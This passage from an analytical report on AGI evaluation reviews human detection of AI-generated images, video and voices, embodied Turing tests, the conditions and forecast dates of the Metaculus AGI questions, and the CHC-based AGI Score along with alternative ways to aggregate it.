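The choice of images may explain much of this difference, since Pavão deliberately used difficult ones. In the other experiment, accuracy on AI-generated images ranged from 32 percent for the most convincing to 99 percent for the least convincing. The average therefore depends on which images researchers select as well as on the image generator, and a different selection could have put it almost anywhere in that range.

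Video tests have the same problem and others. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about ten seconds each. Viewers found it much harder to spot clips that Google's Veo 3 generated from text than clips that another company's model generated from a still image. Since both the model and the method differed, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Viewers were also suspicious of real footage, and recognised genuine nature scenes only 48 percent of the time.

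Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used newer generators, released between July 2025 and March 2026. The clips show one person speaking in public for five seconds, again without sound, so viewers could not check the lips against the words. Viewers recognised only 52.6 percent of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance. But they called only 24 percent of the real clips fake, so they could tell the difference to some extent, though not reliably. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes further than this result.

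A direct comparison makes the viewer's task easier. *Avatar V* (2026), which describes a system that generates video of a person talking, reports a test in which annotators saw a generated clip together with the genuine recording. They picked the genuine one 77.8 percent of the time. In 61.1 percent of cases, at least one of three annotators chose the generated clip, which the paper presents as a sign of strong realism. If all three were only guessing, at least one would choose the generated clip 87.5 percent of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds.

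### Voices

AI can copy a voice well enough to fool most listeners for the length of a sentence. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned particular people's voices from about four minutes of recordings each. Fifty listeners called the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real voices 62 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners heard the same real voices mixed with generic AI voices, which were not modelled on anyone. They called the generic voices human 41 percent of the time and the real ones 81 percent.

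The real recordings were identical in both experiments, so how human a real voice sounds depends partly on the other voices listeners hear. Listeners may have begun to doubt the real voices when the artificial ones were convincing. Lavan and colleagues had also removed breaths and hesitations from every recording to exclude obvious flaws, which may have taken away some clues that a voice was real.

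Other experiments found that listeners struggle to recognize AI voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that listeners correctly identified AI voices only about 60 percent of the time, and judged a clone and the original voice to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of imitation scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. That experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers. The human speakers read from scripts that included the "ums", so unusually wooden acting could explain much of the result. However, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that people cannot reliably detect AI voices without technical help.

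Machines do much worse in spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 397 judges listen to these and other recordings, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, and decide whether the second speaker was human. Judges mistook the best system for a person 31 percent of the time and the worst 7 percent of the time. They recognised real people 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

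Some of the researchers' choices made the test easier for the machines. They discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, as well as many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because the systems could not yet imitate interruptions. The systems still failed, so the result is fairly convincing for the voice systems of 2025. Their memory and logic seemed nearly human, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Judges who knew AI well were right 78.8 percent of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64.2 percent of the time.

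Zhang and colleagues' formula puts several of these results on the same scale. The experiments differ too much for small gaps to mean anything.

| What judges saw or heard | Real recognised as real | AI recognised as AI | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | 74% | 76% | 0.75 |
| Video from a still picture, Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 79% | 0.72 |
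| Video from a written description, Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 43% | 0.54 |
| Video of public speaking, Shykula and colleagues | 76% | 53% | 0.64 |
| Generic voices reading a sentence, Lavan and colleagues | 81% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Cloned voices reading a sentence, Lavan and colleagues | 62% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Best system in spoken conversation, Li and colleagues | 70–87% | 69% | 0.70–0.78 |

### Gestures and robots

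In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) propose a test that uses no language. A judge has one minute to try out gestures and facial expressions on an animated character or a robot, then decides whether software or a hidden person is controlling it. The software passes if most judges think a person is in control.

In their first trial, people rather than software controlled all six characters, which appeared on a large screen and included a penguin, a banana and a toilet. The researchers told the 20 participants that the characters were autonomous and asked them to find out what each could do. The participants made 1,111 attempts to get a reaction, including pretend punches and an effort to peel the banana. Afterwards, only eight participants suspected that a person was controlling any of the characters.

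Since the test requires a majority, the human operators would have failed it. The false information that the characters were autonomous must partly explain this, but appearance seems to have mattered too. Four participants suspected that a person was controlling the human-looking character, while nobody suspected this of the banana or toilet characters. Zhang, Etesam and Lim recommend comparing agents that look alike. A fair test would therefore have software and people take turns controlling the same character, so that the software has to match what a person can achieve with that character.

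In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) used this kind of comparison with a real two-armed robot. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, controlled the robot for 17 participants, and a hidden person controlled it for 17 others. Each participant met the robot four times, twice to ask for information about a university building and twice to decide whether to hand over a package. After each meeting, they judged whether the AI or a person was controlling the robot, and 71 of the 136 judgments (52.2 percent) were correct.

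Participants said "AI" in 103 of the 136 meetings, so this result does not mean that the model imitated a person almost perfectly. They thought a person was in control in 15 of the model's 68 meetings and in 18 of the human operators' 68. Detectability is ½ (18/68 + 53/68) = 0.52, the same as for Lavan's cloned voices, although listeners took most of those clones for people. In the robot experiment, the human operators seemed almost as mechanical as the model, perhaps because they were typing replies for a synthetic voice and following instructions about what to say.

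The experiment also could not show whether a model can move like a person, because the robot used the same voice and movement software whoever was in control. Participants had to judge mainly by its replies and their timing. The sample is small too, since each participant met only one kind of operator and their four verdicts are not independent.

### Success at household tasks

BIGAI, a research institute in Beijing, describes its Tong test in *General Testing*. The test covers six areas: vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. Machines don't have to resemble people to do well. An AI system carries out tasks such as tidying a room in a simulated home, which the software can rearrange at random so that developers can't prepare for one layout. The levels correspond to stages of childhood, such as ages three to four and five to six, and some tests compare machines directly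 with children doing the same tasks.

In one published ranking, based on household tasks that combine several abilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a score of 24.53, and GPT-5 scored 21.54. In another, with tasks generated to suit each unfamiliar home, people scored 74.74, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of any model at 67.70, and GPT-5 scored 60.76. The models date from 2025, so the rankings don't show what the best systems can do now. GPT-5's two scores are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is large enough to show how much a judgment of "nearly human" could depend on who writes the tasks.

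Like the coffee test, the Tong test gives a machine no reason to fake human weaknesses. But success in a simulated home may not carry over to a real one, where drawers stick and socks snag. The test also sets a much lower standard than most definitions of AGI, which compare machines with adults. Few employers could use a system that matched a six-year-old in every area, although it would be remarkably general.

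### Evidence of general ability

Tests of generated images, video and voices provide very little evidence about general ability. A tape recorder playing a real person's voice would be impossible to detect in a listening test, yet it has no intelligence. These tests measure how good a generator's output is when researchers decide what it produces, which matters for fraud and disinformation but not much for AGI. Zhang and colleagues' captioning and object-naming tasks require a bit more ability because the machine has to interpret a picture, but each task covers only a small part of what people can do with a picture.

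Conversation provides better evidence because the machine has to respond to another person. But Li's judges could only listen, and could not interrupt a system or ask it to whisper. Participants in the gesture and robot experiments could choose what to do, which is closer to what Turing had in mind. Those experiments could provide more evidence about general ability if they lasted longer and allowed a wider range of requests. The Tong test provides direct evidence of what a machine can do, but only for the abilities its designers included.

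No published experiment appears to have combined a long interaction, judges who are trying to expose the machine, and several channels at once. The Finnish text test lasted up to 100 minutes, but it used only writing. The robot could see, speak and move, but its meetings lasted less than five minutes on average. Recent video research has not combined all three features either. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) also records where viewers look, but the viewers still only watch the videos.

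The closest work involves video avatars, which can see and hear a person and reply with a voice and a face. *VideoFDB* (2026) presents what its developers believe is the first benchmark for continuous audiovisual conversation in which both sides can speak and react at the same time. In *UUBench*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine avatar systems on single replies to 216 recorded clips and used AI models to score the replies. All nine scored positively for overall reply quality but negatively for responding to what people conveyed with their faces, eyes, heads and hands. When one speaker said "I'm dead" while describing how he had quit his job, an avatar asked whether he was joking, the kind of mistake a hostile judge could spend an hour looking for on a video call.

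GPT-4.5 has passed for a person in text, a voice generator has produced clones that listeners can't reliably detect, and Veo 3 has made silent clips that most viewers take for real. These separate results can't substitute for a combined test, because they come from three different systems and none of those experiments tested whether a system could coordinate words, voice and face while keeping up with another person on a video call.

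## Turing tests inside forecasters' definitions of AGI

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each includes a Turing test among its conditions. One test is text-only, and the other is a long, adversarial test that combines words, pictures and sound. Almost 2,000 people have made forecasts on the question with the multimodal test. People often quote the forecast dates from these questions as dates for AGI without mentioning the conditions.

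### The conditions

Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed that August. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction-market site, contains the full text of an older version of the harder question.

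| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Turing test | Text only, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio files |
| Questions | At least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test of common sense | At least 90% on average across exams in many subjects |
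| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one answer each |
| Seeing and acting | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions |
| One system for everything | Required | Required |

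The Turing test for "weakly general AI" uses only text, but the definition also requires a system to read the exam pages and play the game, which it could not do without some form of sight.

Both questions require one unified system. For "general AI", this means the system can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. The rule excludes a chatbot, an exam program and a factory robot merely packaged together. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a language model that plans the assembly but leaves the movements to a separate controller. Its developers could argue that the model is in charge throughout, and a sceptic could reply that the controller is the kind of specialised part the rule excludes.

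The "general AI" question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it can meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. So the question could resolve without anyone running the tests. A developer's announcement that AGI has arrived, like those of September 2026, would not be enough, because the developer would have to claim that the system can meet these particular conditions.

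### Whether a system has met the "weak" conditions

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, suggested that only the Atari game condition remained to be met. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports his argument that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition. The use of three different models is a minor problem, since a newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did, and the evidence for each condition matters more.

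A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The vase would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" is the vase, but if "tall" is replaced with "low", "it" is the cupboard. GPT-3 is a doubtful example of success on the robust version. OpenAI reported in 2023 that even GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on Winogrande, the test that the forecasting question suggests, just short of the required 90 percent. Models have since improved so much that the best ones of 2026 very probably meet this condition.

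The mathematics condition is easy by current standards. In 2016, a score of 600 out of 800 was at the 75th percentile, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was not limited to images of the exam pages. Systems that now solve mathematical research problems should have no trouble with a school exam. However, one version of the condition requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text and rarely publish the contents, so an outsider could hardly confirm that a leading model met this limit.

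The text-only Turing test is harder to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, describes finals with four judges and four 25-minute rounds. In each round, each judge questioned a different program and person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay calls this test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the round on it.

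Metaculus administrators have also said that they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and paid participants, and even their longer games lasted only 15 minutes. Mollick's claim therefore goes further than the evidence. A current model might well pass, but nobody can win the Loebner Prize's silver medal now that the contest has ended. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous".

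A single contest under the silver rule would also be an unreliable test. A machine so good that every judge had to guess would fool at least two of the four judges only 69 percent of the time. A weaker machine that fooled each judge 30 percent of the time would still win silver in about one contest out of three. The Metaculus condition includes the word "reliably", which suggests that a system should have to pass more than once.

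In Montezuma's Revenge, a game from 1984, the player collects keys and avoids traps in a pyramid of 24 rooms. Finishing the first level does not satisfy the condition, because a player can do so after visiting only 15 of the rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). *TopoExplore* (2026) gives more relevant results for two programs designed for exploration, which reached the last room in about 60 percent of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 or 43 million frames, about twice the limit of 100 hours, which is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second. Some of the faster runs may have met the limit, but the programs can't hold a conversation or take a mathematics exam.

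General-purpose models had the opposite problem. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o could tell from the screen that it needed to fetch the key, but it consistently failed to carry out the moves. GPT-4o is now old, so its failure is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Developers have little commercial reason to test whether a new model can learn this game within 100 hours. If one succeeded, people might still dispute whether a model that had read walkthroughs of a forty-year-old game had learned it from "just visual inputs".

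The Turing test and the game are therefore the clearest reasons this question remains open. The main obstacle for the Turing test is that nobody has held a suitable contest with current models. The specialised programs that play the game are too slow and too narrow, and how well the best general models could play it is uncertain.

### Whether a system has met the "general" conditions

The two-hour Turing test lets participants send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. The judge can ask for files as well as send them, so the test demands more than describing pictures. For example, a judge might ask for a photograph of a spoon balanced on a cup, then an hour later for one of the same table from the other side. A person can do this in a minute, but a machine would have to invent a room and keep it consistent, and any voice message would have to fit the same invented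 person. The test doesn't require live speech or video, however, so a machine with an unnaturally regular speaking rhythm could prepare its recordings without having to take turns in a spoken conversation.

The judges must ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the human participants. The wording does not set a number of judges or a win rate. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on their judgement of a test that apparently nobody has run.

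The subject exams come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The older wording required at least 75 percent in every subject and an average of 90 percent. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which saved a copy of the page in March 2026, shows only the 90 percent average. Dropping the 75 percent minimum makes the condition easier to meet and less sensitive to bad questions. If the answer key were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in one subject, a system that knew every correct answer would fail the older version. OpenAI reported an average above 90 percent for its o1 model in 2024, so systems have probably met the newer version.

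The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark, also by Hendrycks and colleagues. The system gets one attempt at each problem, and its program must pass all the tests. Current models can write much longer programs than these problems need, so they can probably solve them. But this is an inference from other work, and a 90 percent score also depends on the benchmark's tests being correct.

A single demonstration of assembling the model Ferrari, or something equivalent, is enough to meet the robotic condition. The robot has to work on its own from instructions of the kind a hobbyist would follow, which involves identifying small parts, handling them without damage and noticing when two of them don't fit. A robot programmed for one particular kit would not show the required "general robotic capabilities". If a more flexible robot succeeded, the same system would still have to pass the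 Turing test and the exams to settle the question.

The conversation and the car are the strongest reasons to expect this question to stay open for some time. They are also the two conditions that go furthest beyond text. A system could exceed every text-based requirement and still not qualify as "general AI" in this sense.

### Two other long tests

Metaculus also has a question about a Turing test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that they all try in good faith to make the machine lose. The test can use any media as long as it allows natural language, so a text-only test would count.

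The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants. This threshold is more lenient than it sounds because, with five human participants, half the judges need to rate the machine above only one of them. It can therefore pass even if the other half rank it last, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected if judges were guessing. The requirement for expert judges partly offsets this leniency.

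The best-known bet on the Turing test is also about a long version. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass by 2029. *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records the stakes as $20,000 for a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The people, like the computer, may invent their life histories.

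The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the human candidates, so it can pass without seeming the most human.

Real people could fail the first part. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, judges recognised them as human only 66 percent of the time. At that rate, a computer exactly as convincing as a person would get at least two of the three votes in about 73 percent of trials. Each test session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, has to settle such details.

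One advantage of this bet over the Metaculus questions is that somebody is supposed to run the test. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, plans a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil or others can call for earlier ones if they pay for them. A pass in somebody else's experiment does not count. Kurzweil has accepted such strictness even when it did not help him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that after promoters announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he found it lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

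Forecasters have disagreed about Kurzweil's chances. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and a copy of the page from 30 October 2025 shows that they gave him an 85 percent chance. Less than a month later, two related markets listed by Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52 and 55 percent. Such a large gap under the same rules suggests that neither site's figures are very reliable.

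### How the dates moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one median date. The table shows that date in stored copies of the two main questions.

| Date of copy | Source | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Metaculus | 11 December 2026 | Not shown |
| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | Not shown | 4 April 2030 |
| 9 August 2025 | Metaculus | Not shown | July 2032 |
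| 30 October 2025 | Anthony | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | Longterm Wiki | Not shown | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | Metaculus | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | Metaculus | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" became 18 months later, so it stayed about two years away. The date for "general AI" became more than three years later between February and October 2025. Both dates then became much earlier in the second half of 2026. A copy from 26 July still gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for "general AI", so nearly all of that change happened within three months.

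Earlier swings were even larger. The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for "weakly general AI", based on 747 forecasters. The median had been October 2042 about a year before, and around 2050 in early 2020. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open.

Some stored copies are older than their storage dates suggest. One copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has a storage date of 17 November 2025 and a forecast of 21 October 2027. But it lists 1,523 forecasters, fewer than the 1,554 in the copy from December 2024. Since that number normally only grows, the forecast was probably about a year old. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has the same problem. Checking the number of forecasters as well as the dates can help identify these older copies.

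There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median. In the October 2026 copy, the middle half of the combined forecast for "general AI" runs from March 2028 to October 2036. For "weakly general AI" it runs from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so it begins a month before the copy. Some users may not have updated their forecasts. But a past date can also make sense, because the "general AI" question uses the date when developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgement comes later. If the same rule applies to "weakly general AI", a forecaster might believe that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has tested it yet.

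### What the dates predict

Each date depends on both a system having certain abilities and people recognising this under the question's rules. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that some system will be able to meet all the "weak" conditions by the end of 2027, but only a 50 percent chance that, if so, anyone will organise the Turing test and the game by then. The chance that the question resolves by that date is 45 percent. A forecaster who became more confident about AI but less confident that anyone would run the Atari test could reasonably choose a later date. This may partly explain why the forecast kept moving later while models improved, though the copies don't record people's reasons.

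Forecasters may also pay more attention to a question's title than to its conditions. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after "weakly general AI". Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before "general AI". The comparison is rough because different groups answered the questions and medians don't strictly add up. The order could be right if a machine became superintelligent at a computer before any single system could also build the model Ferrari, but it would seem absurd to anyone who read "general AI" as simply a stage on the way to superintelligence.

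The conditions for "general AI" can be too strict and too weak at the same time. They exclude a system that does every office job better than the best professionals but has no robotic ability, yet they might admit one that passes all four tests but can't learn a new job. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the second possibility with the example of a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself. In April 2026, the market's probability that its author would not want to call the winning system AGI was 76 percent, but the market was too small for that figure to mean much.

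Different questions can also produce the same date by coincidence. Manifold's *AGI When?* relies on a high-quality Turing test and does not include the model car task. A commenter there once noted that its forecast and the Metaculus forecast for "general AI" both stood at 2030, "with different definitions though". The match does not independently confirm that AGI will arrive in 2030, because a system could pass Manifold's Turing test years before it met Metaculus's other conditions.

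## Intelligence measured as a profile of cognitive abilities

Metaculus tests for general AI with four tasks that have little in common, so a system could complete all four and still lack an ability that almost everyone has. Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test a machine on each. Psychologists have worked on such lists for more than a century, mainly to describe how people differ.

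### Broad and narrow abilities

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across many people. For example, people who score well on vocabulary will probably also score well on history, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads will probably also be good at reading plans. Psychologists treat each group of tests as evidence of an ability that all the tests in it draw on.

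Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of many such studies into a hierarchy of abilities. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as memory span, which people use to repeat a short list of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as working memory, which includes memory span and the control of attention. The top level is general intelligence.

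*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, at least implicitly, since around 2000. Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, helped develop the theory, so this assessment is not entirely independent. The paper also cites critics of the theory, such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

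Factor analysis can find only abilities on which people differ, because an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no variation in scores. This limitation matters more for machines than for people. Almost every adult can remember a morning conversation well enough to continue it in the afternoon, so a test of this would tell a psychologist little about most adults, but a machine may be unable to do it at all.

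### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both versatility (breadth) and proficiency (skill). The paper adapts CHC theory into ten domains worth ten points each. The total is the AGI Score, and the threshold for AGI is 100 percent. The table shows the published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
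|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
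| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
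| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that learned habits can't solve. To get the two points for deduction, a system has to answer 86 percent of the questions in a set of logic puzzles correctly, about as well as people do. Two more points depend on understanding what other people know. In one example, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she probably knows that the chips inside are mouldy. One problem in the planning test is to schedule a 14-day trip to three European cities, including a meeting with a friend, using the available direct flights.

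The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of patterns has one piece missing. Hendrycks and his co-authors keep two private sets and present each puzzle both as a picture and in words. Each version is worth two points. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two at the 90th or above. The last point is for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the system is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out the sorting rule, then notice when it changes. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, understanding other minds and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for card sorting. GPT-4 got no points in the whole domain.

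A perfect AGI Score is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a place in the top tenth, and the tests in science, social science and history require the highest grade on American advanced high-school exams, which often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take them. The paper acknowledges that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) also wanted an educational standard, limiting Turing tests to college-educated adults and machines imitating them. He had in mind Eugene Goostman, the 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

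Models from 2026 appear to have no published AGI Scores. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone may grade a system using the published tasks, so a newer score would mean little without the grader's name.

The 57 percent is therefore a year-old result, and progress since then may have raised it less than expected. GPT-5 already scored full marks in mathematics, so a newer model that solves research problems can't score higher there. Most of the points GPT-5 missed are in memory, vision, hearing and speed.

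Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering can probably supply nearly all the abilities that current models lack. The exception is long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these forecasts, but he gave no scores for those models.

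### How to combine the scores

GPT-5 has an AGI Score of 57 percent, where 100 percent would match a well-educated adult, but its scores on the ten individual abilities range from 0 to 10. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store long-term memories, could still score 90 percent overall. The paper compares the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

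If the weakest part sets the limit, an average is the wrong way to combine the scores. One alternative is to take the lowest score, which is 0 for both models. Another is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so both models score 0 again, and the result shows none of the progress between 2023 and 2025.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, its ordinary average would have gone from 57 to 58 percent, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 49 percent. That is too large an increase for one point earned by remembering a phone number. A system can score zero on an ability it partly has, because most parts of the test are all-or-nothing. GPT-4, for example, could solve some logic puzzles, but not enough to earn a point.

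*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise. It uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = (the average of sᵖ over the ten domains)^(1/p)

Here s is a domain score and p controls how much a weak domain counts. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls to 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence. The proposed measure combines the results for every p from −1 to 1, so a weak domain lowers the overall score but doesn't determine the result alone. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

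The paper argues that 24 percent is more realistic than the ordinary average because GPT-5 scores similarly low on difficult reasoning benchmarks, including 10 to 18 percent on one. But a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions, so a similar score is not evidence that GPT-5 is 24 percent of the way to AGI.

The weight given to each domain also affects the result. *A Definition of AGI* gives every domain ten points to reward breadth, but acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. The table shows how the result changes if a grader leaves out three of the domains or uses a different rule.

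| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains, equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Without knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 13% | 40% |
| *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 could score anywhere from 0 to 100 percent depending on how the domains are weighted, since it has full marks in two domains and none in another. The weights inside each domain are just as debatable. Transcribing speech earns up to four points, twice as many as deduction, and a natural-sounding voice earns as many as calculus.

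GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks in every domain also scores 100 percent whatever the weights are. If the weights are arbitrary, that is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim "57 percent of the way to AGI", but a much weaker reason to reject the definition itself.

### How far a text-only system could get

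The AGI Score depends heavily on seeing and hearing. The appendices of *A Definition of AGI* describe how to test each part of the score, so readers can work out the highest score for a system that can only read and write. Some parts mix written tasks with pictures or sounds, so the table gives two estimates. The strict count includes a part only if written tasks are enough to earn its points. The generous count also includes parts that a tester could reasonably run in writing.

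| Domain | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 8 |
| Working memory | 2 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 5 | 8 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **56** | **65** |

The nine-point difference comes from popular culture, card sorting, some of the memory tests and four of the speed tests. In one memory test, for example, the system has to recall which hobby belongs to which fictional person. This can be done in writing, but other versions of the test use faces and voices. Even on the generous count, the system cannot earn 35 of the points.

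A text-only system that did everything possible in writing would therefore score about as well as GPT-5. Even if it could converse faultlessly for years, never invent a fact and remember everything its partner told it, it would be only a little more than halfway to AGI under this definition.

On the strict count, GPT-5 earned about 45 of the 56 points that can be tested in writing, but only 12 of the other 44. Of the 11 points it lost in writing, five were for long-term memory, four for making up facts and two for speed.

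The paper leaves out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The same reasoning seems to apply to eyes and ears. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would lose at least 16 points on the tests as written: ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the drawn versions of the matrix puzzles. Separate totals for writing, vision and hearing would stop blindness from looking like a lack of intelligence.

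### Other lists of abilities

Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, but draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

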